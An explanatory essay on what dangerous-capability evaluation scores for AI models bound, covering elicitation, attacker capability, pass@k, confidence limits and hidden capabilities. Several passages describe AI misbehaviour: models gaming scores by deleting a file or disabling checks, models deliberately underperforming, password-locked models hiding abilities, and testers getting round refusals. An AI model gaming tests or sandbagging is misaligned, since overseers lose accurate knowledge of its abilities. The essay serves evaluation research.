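# What dangerous-capability scores are lower bounds on

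## What does it mean to call a test score a lower bound?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run these tests on their strongest models before release, and so do government institutes in several countries. The model works through a set of tasks, and the testers report a score, often the share of tasks it completed. Developers and governments use the score to decide what safeguards the model needs.

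Hardly any test poses the dangerous task itself. Testers use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, such as virology exam questions or hacking exercises on a practice network. To choose them, testers need a theory of how the harm would come about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one common design as a bottleneck assessment. Experts name a skill whose absence now holds would-be attackers back, such as practical laboratory work, and testers check whether the model supplies it. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), some AI companies have run such studies on the planning of biological attacks.

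OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a score leads to a decision. The company set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No automated test measures that directly, so OpenAI planned automated tests of proxies and fixed in advance an "indicative threshold" for each, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, an internal committee could conclude that the model lacked the capability and ask for nothing further, or it could order a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. A cautious developer leaves a safety margin between the score that triggers action and the level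 of ability it fears, and that margin has to cover whatever abilities the tests missed.

How far a score falls below what a model can do depends on how hard the testers try. A language model's performance varies with its instructions, its tools, the time it has to reason and the number of attempts that count. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes it as a process of experiment. Testers reword tasks the model misread, raise its reasoning effort or find a way round its refusals, and record how each change affects the results. The Network advises them to tune their methods on some of the tasks and report the score on the rest, typically 20–30%, to avoid fitting the methods to the questions they report on. It adds that elicitation sometimes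 aims to measure how the model performs in ordinary use rather than the most it can do.

Here, a "procedure" means a complete way of getting a result from a model, including its prompts, tools, any further training, the number of tries and the people involved. Every score comes from a particular procedure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing set-up if it doesn't describe how the result was elicited.

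### The usual argument

When people in the field call a test score a lower bound, they mean that the model's true capability is at least as large as the score and may be much larger. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because a better prompt or another week of training might have got it through. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the argument in full in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace and cites them for it.

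Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success shows the model has the ability, and that safeguards must at least cover what it has already done. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, which they illustrate with a test of hacking skill. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Researchers at Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs it step by step. With it, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several. No one could have predicted this from the original 5%, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way of knowing when they have elicited everything a model can do. They also worry that a model that narrowly fails every component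 of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in the prompt while doing the task.

A lower bound is awkward for regulators and anyone else deciding on a release, who would like to know the most a model can do. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, accepts that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that their whole point is to bound capabilities from above. Barnett and Thiergart offer a partial solution where the danger is misuse by people. Testers need not find everything the model can do if they can get more out of it than any attacker could. This is more plausible when testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model that never went through safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). Even so, Barnett and Thiergart thought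 that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this standard. They also saw no equivalent solution for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

The argument in that passage begins with what the model can do but ends, at least for misuse, with what certain people could get it to do. A test that underestimates the model's abilities may well overestimate what those people could get from it.

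### A lower bound in mathematical form

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the usual argument into a statistical model. They line up all tests along a single scale of danger, $y$. The AI system has a true level on that scale, $y_t$, which nobody observes directly. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger:

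$$\hat{y} = \sup\{y : M(y) = 1\}$$

Here $M(y)=1$ means that the tests have caught the system achieving danger level $y$. Tests are imperfect and can miss an ability that is there, so the model includes a "test sensitivity" $r(y)$, the rate at which testing around level $y$ picks up danger. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level $x$ is then

$$F(x) = \exp\left(-\int_x^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

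The estimate stops at $x$ only if all the testing between $x$ and the true level misses the capability. This is less likely when those tests are more sensitive. If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, the estimate is on average about $1/k$ below the true level.

In one illustration from Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the capability threshold is 5. If testing is weak but equally sensitive along the whole scale, the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. So a lower bound can be correct but too far below the true level to be much use as a warning.

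The estimate $\hat{y}$ is a lower bound because Bova and colleagues assume that any test aimed above the true level fails, so the estimate can never exceed $y_t$. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge in a footnote that false positives would break it. False positives do happen in practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of AI models that find a benchmark's answers online or disable the checks that their code would fail.

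It is harder to say what $y$ stands for. Bova and colleagues deliberately leave the nature of the danger open and count this among the model's strengths, since the same equations then apply to any capability. They acknowledge that real evaluations are difficult to place on the scale. But nobody can judge the assumption of automatic failure without knowing what the scale measures. If $y_t$ is the most that anyone could get the AI system to do, a genuine success in a company's laboratory cannot exceed it. If $y_t$ is what a lone amateur could get the system to do, a well-equipped laboratory might easily exceed it, and the supposed lower bound would be too high.

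### At least as large as what?

Published statements of the lower-bound view differ on what the scores are lower bounds on. Barnett and Thiergart describe a lower bound on AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues treat the worst behaviours that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do in the worst case. OpenAI refers to capabilities that may emerge in real-world use and misuse. A model's capabilities and the harm it could do are different quantities, so a lower bound on one is not necessarily a lower bound on the other.

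Even a plain benchmark score is ambiguous in this way. In guidance summarised by Executive Gov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and require different calculations. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but that real attacks are not drawn from a set of questions. The object under test can also be defined in different ways. Mahran distinguishes the bare model, for which a prompt is another input, from the deployed system, which includes its prompts and tools, so changing a prompt makes it a different system.

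In metrology, the science of measurement, the missing item is called the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it in its International Vocabulary of Metrology as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" is important because an earlier edition defined the measurand as the particular quantity subject to measurement, which comes close to meaning whatever the instrument happened to respond to. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* explains that the newer wording requires analysts to work out what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

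JCGM's vocabulary entry *2.3 measurand* uses the example of a steel rod. Someone wants the rod's length at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C. Steel expands as it warms, so the reading is slightly too long and needs a correction. If they had wanted the length at 26 °C, the same reading would have been slightly too short. The same careful measurement is therefore an overestimate of the length at 20 °C and a lower bound on the length at 26 °C, and nobody can tell from the ruler alone which of these applies.

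Sometimes the specification is too loose for any correction. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip-making, gives the example of a line on a chip, whose width could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom, or some kind of average. Until someone chooses a definition, a range of values is correct. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand (the quantity to be measured). It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, and reducing it takes a fuller definition rather than a better instrument. Both concepts remain in the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026).

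Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, proposed carrying this discipline over to AI by treating benchmark datasets as instruments, whose precision researchers should report as they would for a scale or a clock. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, already use the word "measurand" for the object of an AI evaluation. But Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from NIST's centre for AI standards, observe that many evaluations still lack a precise statement of what they measured. This gap is serious in dangerous-capability testing, because "what the model can do" leaves open who is using it, with which tools and for how long, and error bars on the score do not cover those differences.

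### Three candidates

The quantity that a dangerous-capability score should measure or bound can be called the reference capability. Three candidates are in common use, often without a label. An ordinary product test shows how they differ. Suppose a magazine reviews a set of lock picks, and its reviewer, a trained locksmith working at a bench, opens seven out of ten practice locks.

The maximum capability is the best performance that any procedure could get from the model, with no limit on effort, money or further training. For the lock picks, it is how many of the ten locks the most skilled person imaginable could open with them, given unlimited time. That number is at least seven, because the reviewer has already opened seven.

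The attacker's capability is the best performance an attacker can achieve with stated access, compute, skill and time. It has a separate value for each attacker, so the term means little until someone has described the attacker. A burglar with a week's practice and ten minutes in the dark might open three of the same ten locks, in which case the reviewer's seven is far too high. A gang with a workshop and a retired locksmith might open nine.

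Real-world success is how often people using the model would complete the harmful task outside a test. In the lock-pick example, that task is burglary. A burglar also has to choose a house, avoid the neighbours and get away with the goods, and lock picks don't help with any of that. But the lock on the back door may be easier to pick than any the reviewer tested. The proportion of burglaries that succeed could therefore be above or below seven in ten, and readers can't tell which from the magazine's test.

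## Under what conditions is a score a lower bound on a given capability?

The locksmith's score of seven out of ten is a lower bound for an ideal lock-picker, who can do everything the locksmith did at the bench. It is far too high for a burglar, who has to work in the dark and can't do all of those things. Whether an AI model's score is a lower bound depends on the same comparison, which we can make exact with a little notation.

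### The inequality

Fix a task and a metric, meaning a rule that turns attempts at the task into a number. Let $V(p)$ be the expected result of procedure $p$, which is the average it would give if someone ran it a great many times. Let $F$ be the set of procedures open to some reference actor, who might be a lone amateur, a criminal group or an imaginary actor with no limits at all. The actor's capability is the best expected result in that set:

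$$C(F) = \max_{p \in F} V(p)$$

Suppose the testers used procedure $e$. If $e$ belongs to $F$, then $V(e) \le C(F)$, because a maximum is at least as large as every value it was chosen from. No other condition is required, so even a low-effort evaluation gives a valid bound, though probably a low one.

If $e$ lies outside $F$, the testers' result could be above or below the actor's capability. The bound still holds only if the actor can use some other procedure $q$ that does at least as well, since then $V(e) \le V(q) \le C(F)$. For example, an attacker might lack the testers' own software but be able to download an equally good substitute. The testers' score is no evidence that the substitute is equally good, so someone has to show that separately.

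Checking whether $e$ belongs to $F$ requires a description of $F$. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of companies' safety policies, discusses one policy that ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave it 75% on that criterion and asked what resources the company assumed attackers to have. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives a fuller description. Before OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

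### Which bounds carry over

Write $A$ for the set of all procedures. (Whether $A$ has a well-defined maximum is a problem in its own right, but the argument here needs only that it contains every attacker's set.) Since $F$ lies inside $A$, the best result in $F$ can't exceed the best result in $A$. For any lower bound $L$ on the attacker's capability,

$$L \le C(F) \le C(A)$$

A lower bound on what an attacker could get from a model is also a lower bound on the model's maximum capability. If an amateur can get a model to complete 30% of some tasks, the most that anyone could get is at least 30%. The reverse does not hold. If a laboratory gets 70%, the maximum is at least 70%, but an amateur might still get only 5%.

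Upper bounds carry over from the model to attackers, the reverse of lower bounds. If no procedure could get the model above 80%, then no attacker could either. But a limit on what amateurs can get from the model doesn't limit what the model can do.

Two attackers may each be able to do things the other can't, in which case a bound on what one can do doesn't transfer to the other. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) gives the example of software developers who attack the critical infrastructure that employs them. Such a developer may know little about hacking but starts inside the network, while a foreign intelligence service has far more skill but has to get in first. Testers and attackers can differ in the same way. The paper notes that some AI developers cut their test environments off from the internet for safety, while real attackers normally have a connection.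 Without further argument, a score from expert testers working offline is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what an amateur with internet access could do.

The inequality compares procedures on one fixed task. Moving from a practice network to a defended company changes the task, so arguments about who can run which procedure cannot extend the chain to real-world success.

### Evaluator-only advantages

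An evaluator-only advantage is something the testers have and the attacker lacks, such as an answer key, a version of the model that never refuses, private training data or an expert to operate the model. If the testers use one, the attacker can't carry out the same procedure. The score may still be a lower bound on the model's maximum capability, but it is no longer automatically a lower bound on what the attacker can get the model to do.

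Whether an evaluator has an advantage over an attacker depends on the attacker and on how the developer releases the model. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. Anyone can download that model's weights, so an attacker with the skill and hardware could do the same, and the non-refusing version gives the evaluator no advantage over that attacker. If the public can reach a model only through a company's servers, a non-refusing version may be a large advantage. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. A novice may therefore be unable to reach the resulting scores, even with the weights.

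The same advantages help a tester who wants an upper bound. If the testers' procedure does at least as well as everything in the attacker's set, then $V(e) \ge C(F)$, and the score is an upper bound on what the attacker could get. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testing for misuse may depend on such advantages. Wallace and colleagues used a non-refusing version of OpenAI's o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers might extract from the ordinary version by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

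OpenAI used similar reasoning in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6. To rule out "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its classification, OpenAI gave the model large amounts of computing and automatic checkers that verified its progress in stages. The model still produced no working exploit of critical severity against the hardened software in the test. This failure is stronger evidence of a limit because the model had so much help, but it isn't proof.

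A report can also include a figure that nobody obtained from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how involved in creating biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the figure rose to 90%. OpenAI correctly calls such adjusted figures a conservative upper bound on performance, since they assume that the model would have got all those questions right. No procedure produced 90% from the model's own answers, so the inequality gives no reason to treat it as a lower bound. The 63% came from a procedure that somebody ran, so it can serve as a lower bound for any actor able to run the same one.

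### Ten tries and an answer key

Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that ten tries all fail is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Researchers call this figure pass@10. In general, if each try succeeds with probability $s$, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-s)^k$. To estimate it, testers usually collect a larger number of answers, $n$, and mark them all. If $c$ are correct, they work out what share of the possible batches of $k$ answers would contain at least one correct answer, using a formula that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out:

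$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Nobody has to pick the correct answer out of the batch, because the answer key has already identified it.

Suppose someone can ask the model ten times but can act on only one answer, and can't tell good answers from bad. Picking one at random gives them a 10% chance of success. The testers' figure is six and a half times too high for this person, even though the model and the task are the same as before.

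The 65% is a valid lower bound on the capability of an attacker who can make ten tries and learns when one has worked. Such attackers exist in the setting of *COGNITION* (2025), which studies AI models that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. A website confirms a correct answer by letting the visitor through, so an attacker with several attempts doesn't need an answer key. That attacker may even succeed more often than the formula implies, because the formula assumes the same success rate on every try. In a separate experiment, *COGNITION* therefore let the model review its failed answers and change its strategy before trying again.

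Whether the 65% is a lower bound on maximum capability depends on the metric. If the task counts as done when any of ten tries succeeds, the answer key is used only for marking, and 65% is a lower bound. If the task requires a single final answer, the key is also used to choose that answer, so it is part of the procedure. $A$ should exclude procedures that use the key, because such a procedure could copy out the solution and score 100% regardless of the model's capability. The 65% is then a lower bound only if some way of choosing without the key scores at least 65%.

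Most real actors can check answers better than chance but less reliably than an answer key would. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) states that any method for choosing among $k$ answers has a success rate of at most pass@$k$, and reaches that rate only if it picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, there is a limit to how far more tries can raise the success rate. Suppose 10% of tries are correct and the checker accepts all of them, but it also accepts wrong answers that make up another 5% of tries. If the attacker uses the first accepted answer, the success rate is only two-thirds, even with unlimited tries.

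| Means of checking | One try | Ten tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| Also accepts some wrong answers (5% of tries) | 10% | 54% | 67% |
| None, so the actor picks at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In experiments, models generate a right answer among several attempts considerably more often than selection methods without the answer key pick it out. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tested models as research agents. GPT-4o succeeded on 35.3% of tasks with one try and on 48.2% when the official tests picked the best of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31.8% to 42.2%. Letting the model judge its own attempts recovered only part of the gain. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained selection method did better than taking the most common of 16 answers, but on a hard set of 441 problems it closed only about 13% of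 the gap between that vote and pass@16. Changing the model that generated the answers raised pass@16 by 2.8 percentage points, while the selector's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Pass@$k$ can therefore rise while a user without the answer key gains almost nothing.

The number of tries needs as much scrutiny as the checker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published source code for flaws on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unseen on a live system. OpenAI reported the single-try rate on one of GPT-5.6's hacking tests because defenders can watch for repeated attempts. The success rate over repeated tries can be much higher than the single-try rate. The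 security company Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

A model's average success rate on one try isn't enough to calculate its success rate over several tries. Suppose a model averages 10% over many tasks. Ten tries bring it to 65% if it has a 10% chance on each task, but leave it at 10% if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* warns that further training can move the two rates in opposite directions, so that a model improves on the first try and gets worse over 256. Which of two models is more dangerous may therefore depend on how many tries the attacker has.

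### What an attacker could get and would get

$C(F)$ is what an actor could get from the model by using the best procedure within reach. Real attackers may never find that procedure. If $\pi(p)$ is the probability that an attacker ends up using procedure $p$, then what the attacker would get, on average, is

$$W = \sum_{p \in F} \pi(p)\,V(p) \le C(F)$$

A score can be a lower bound on what each member of a group could achieve and still be higher than the group's average. Suppose testers succeed 65% of the time with ten tries and a reliable way of checking, and 10% of the time when they act on the first answer. Every member of the group has the same ten tries and way of checking, but only one in five thinks of using them, and the rest act on the first answer. The group's average success rate is then $0.2 \times 65\% + 0.8 \times 10\%$, or 21%, which is about a third of the testers' 65%.

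A lower bound on what the group could achieve isn't a lower bound on what it would achieve, though an upper bound on what it could achieve also limits what it would achieve. Evidence about actual behaviour can provide a lower bound on what the group could achieve. If its members average 21% in a trial, the best procedure open to them must achieve at least 21%.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines a dangerous capability as a potential, meaning what people could do with a model. It leaves out the harm they actually do, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the model's output. One good reason for this definition is that the gap between what attackers could do and what they actually do can close without any change to the model. Once somebody publishes the ten-try method, attackers who were always able to run it will start to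 do so. The luckiest attacker also matters more than the average one where a single success would be a disaster. If ten attackers each have an independent one-in-five chance of finding the method, the chance that at least one of them does is 89%. For estimating how much harm to expect in an ordinary year, though, $W$ is the relevant quantity and $C(F)$ may be much too high.

### Sampling error

The inequality applies to the expected result $V(e)$, but testers observe only a sample. Suppose they run the ten-try procedure once on each of 20 similar tasks and it succeeds on 13. The score is 65%, but the true rate could be lower if the testers were lucky.

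The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact lower limit. It looks for the true success rate $\theta$ at which a result of 13 or more would turn up just 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=13}^{20}\binom{20}{i}\theta^i(1-\theta)^{20-i} = 0.05$$

The solution, $\theta \approx 44.2\%$, is the one-sided 95% lower limit. Testers who always calculated the limit this way would set it above the true rate at most 5% of the time. They can therefore defend only about 44% as a lower bound, even for an attacker who can do everything they did. With 130 successes on 200 tasks, the score would still be 65%, but the limit would rise to about 59%.

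The calculation also qualifies the usual claim that one success shows a model can do something. One success in one try shows that the chance of success isn't zero, but the 95% lower limit on that chance is only 5%. That may be alarming enough if the attacker can try repeatedly, though it is weak evidence that the model would succeed again on request.

The method assumes that the results are independent. If twenty tasks all depend on the same trick, they provide closer to one task's worth of evidence than twenty, and the true limit is lower than the formula gives.

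### Errors that break the bound for every actor

An advantage that only the evaluator has changes whose capability a score bounds. Some other faults make the score too high even for the procedure that produced it, and then it may not be a lower bound even on maximum capability. Bova and colleagues excluded such cases from their model by assuming that any test above the system's true level fails.

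Leaked answers are the best-known reason a score can fail to be a lower bound. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that attempted an exercise from a public hacking competition, in which the goal was to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. Before touching the file, the model wrote out a command and its expected output, which contained the correct text. It had evidently seen the exercise in training. The model could solve that exercise and would have done so on every run, but this was no evidence that it could solve new ones.

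OpenAI suspects something similar is behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Such recall would help an attacker facing unpatched software, so the score may still be a lower bound on Astra's ability to exploit old flaws, but it isn't a lower bound on its ability to exploit unfamiliar ones. To test that ability, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

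Scoring errors can also make a score overstate a capability, in which case it is not a lower bound. Gekker and colleagues mention an AI system that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing and earned a nearly perfect score. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the automatic score stayed too high however many solutions the model generated. The rate of false positives was higher on harder benchmarks, which is a problem for dangerous-capability testing, where the hardest tasks matter most.

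The last fault can occur even when every mark is correct. Testers often try many prompts and tools on the same tasks and report the best result. Suppose they compare twenty procedures, each with a true success rate of 40%, on 20 tasks. Each procedure has about a 2% chance of scoring 13 or more by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 35%. The testers would then report a score of at least 65% and a lower limit of at least 44%, both above the true rate of 40%. Reporting the chosen procedure's score on held-back tasks, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises, reduces this risk because only one procedure is scored on them.

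## Is there such a thing as the most a model can do?

A genuine success can't exceed the most a model could do, whatever advantages the testers had, so maximum capability is the easiest reference for a score to be a lower bound on. But it is hard to decide what belongs in $A$, the set of all procedures.

### With no limits, every model has the same maximum

Suppose $A$ includes unlimited further training. Someone could take a small model that can't write a working program and keep training it until it can. They could even replace all its weights with those of a much better model of the same architecture. The maximum would then be the same for every model with that architecture, including an untrained one with random weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on particular material, differs from the original training only in amount, so there is no natural point at which testers stop eliciting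 abilities the model already has and start adding new ones.

Unlimited tries cause the same problem. A program that types characters at random has some tiny chance of typing a working exploit. If the chance is one in a trillion, a trillion tries will produce at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-12})^{10^{12}} \approx 63\%$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or sharpens existing ones, avoids this problem by defining capability as the chance of success within a computing budget. It separates tasks where that chance is effectively zero from tasks the model solves reliably, with an uncertain region between them. Under this definition, the random typist has almost no capabilities, but only because of where the budget and the two thresholds were set.

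Allowing unlimited tools is no better as a definition of the most a model can do, because a weak model could then hand its task to a stronger one and get the same score.

The maximum still exists in a mathematical sense. No success rate can exceed 100%, so the rates of all possible procedures have a least upper bound, even if no procedure reaches it. But on any task that some AI system can do, that bound will be close to 100% for almost every model. It would therefore be true that this model's maximum is at least 30%, but the same would be true of the untrained model.

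A useful maximum therefore needs a smaller set, $A_{\text{own}}$, containing only the procedures whose results count as the model's own. A success is a lower bound on this maximum only if $A_{\text{own}}$ contains the testers' procedure or one that does at least as well. The scores that Wallace and colleagues got by training gpt-oss further are lower bounds on its maximum if $A_{\text{own}}$ includes further training, but they may exceed that maximum if it includes only prompting.

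### Counting what a prompt can reach

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as possessing a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. If a suitable prompt exists but the testers don't know it, the capability is hidden from them.

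Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well testers could uncover hidden capabilities by deliberately hiding some. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Because the models performed well with it, the researchers knew the ability was there and could attribute any shortfall to the elicitation method.

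Fine-tuning usually recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even if they had different passwords. Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on the answers of a weaker model, Llama 7B, overtook it but often stayed far below their own full performance.

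Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no demonstrations. This recovered most of the performance on programming and criticising code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so found few good solutions to reinforce.

These results suggest a broader rule, under which a model's abilities include whatever a small amount of training brings out. One worked solution contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. The argument gets weaker as the training gets longer, and it fails for simple skills, since a few examples might be enough to teach a model a new cipher. Nobody has a principled threshold for what counts as a small amount of training.

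Under the prompt-based definition, a model lacks any ability that no prompt can bring out, even if anyone with the weights could easily bring it out with light fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They intended the definition to cover abilities that people could misuse through a company's interface or that a misaligned model could use by itself.

Even definitions based on prompts can disagree about what a model can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs, so an ability that no prompt can reach might still be latent. The paper also counts a capability as present only if performance is high on average over a range of prompts. If one prompt in a hundred succeeds 90% of the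 time and the rest never succeed, the average is only 0.9%. That average describes ordinary use fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what a determined person could get the model to do.

Researchers have since tried stronger ways to hide a capability and other ways to recover it. As Mahran recounts, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also tested "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal processing when they would use the capability. Prompting recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model.

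Mahran also describes work by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. Models working at their true level got steadily worse, but models told to underperform improved significantly in all 17 pairings of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. This is unusually good evidence that the original model had the ability, because random noise carries no information about the task and could hardly have added it.

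### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed human ability by asking whether a person would do something if they tried. Some now apply this idea to AI models, and say that a model can do a task if, in some set-up, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. One test for an attempt is whether the output changes with the substance of the problem but not when only the wording changes.

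Gekker and colleagues saw a model recite the hidden text of a hacking exercise before it had opened the file. If testers changed the text and ran the exercise again, a model that extracted the text would give the new version, while one reciting from memory would still give the old one. On the conditional account, the recitation was not an attempt at extraction, so it is no evidence that the model can extract the text.

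Refusals don't count as attempts either, so training a model to refuse makes attempts rarer but leaves the capability in place. This result makes sense for anyone worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

The account has a problem if refusal training works perfectly. Suppose no prompt ever produces an attempt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so on this account it keeps a capability that no user can elicit. The same problem arises with people. A man with a severe phobia might succeed in picking up a spider if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, and it seems odd to insist that he is able to do it.

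Counting only the tasks a model attempts can also raise its score. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks, attempts 40 and completes 30. It has succeeded on 30% of the tasks and 75% of its attempts. The 75% is a fair estimate for the whole set only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. If the model would have failed every task it refused, its true success rate on the set is 30%, so 75% is not a lower bound.

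### Pricing improvements in training compute

Another approach is to measure the help that a model receives, without ruling on whether the results are the model's own. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what they call post-training enhancements. These include prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each one, they estimated how much more compute the developer would have had to spend on the original training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute $T$ and given the enhancement performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with $T'$, then

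$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{T'}{T}$$

In one example from the survey, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose among them. Together they did better than a model with 175 billion parameters without this help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26 times. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 times, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

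This scheme defines a model's own ability as what it can do unaided, and treats everything else as an addition to which the formula assigns a value. The formula doesn't work for agents, which are models whose scaffolds let them run code, store notes or browse the web. An unaided model can't do those things at any size, so $T'$ is undefined. Davidson and colleagues accept that the measure is meaningless in such cases, which are common in realistic hacking tests.

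The measure also gives extremely large results where extra training compute barely improves performance. Davidson and colleagues sometimes had to assume that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. On one question-answering benchmark they assumed 15 points. An agent scaffold had added 39 points, so its estimated gain was $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If they had assumed 10 points, the estimate would have been nearly 8,000. For the mathematics model Minerva, the same method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one benchmark. They concede that some of their estimates for Minerva look implausibly high.

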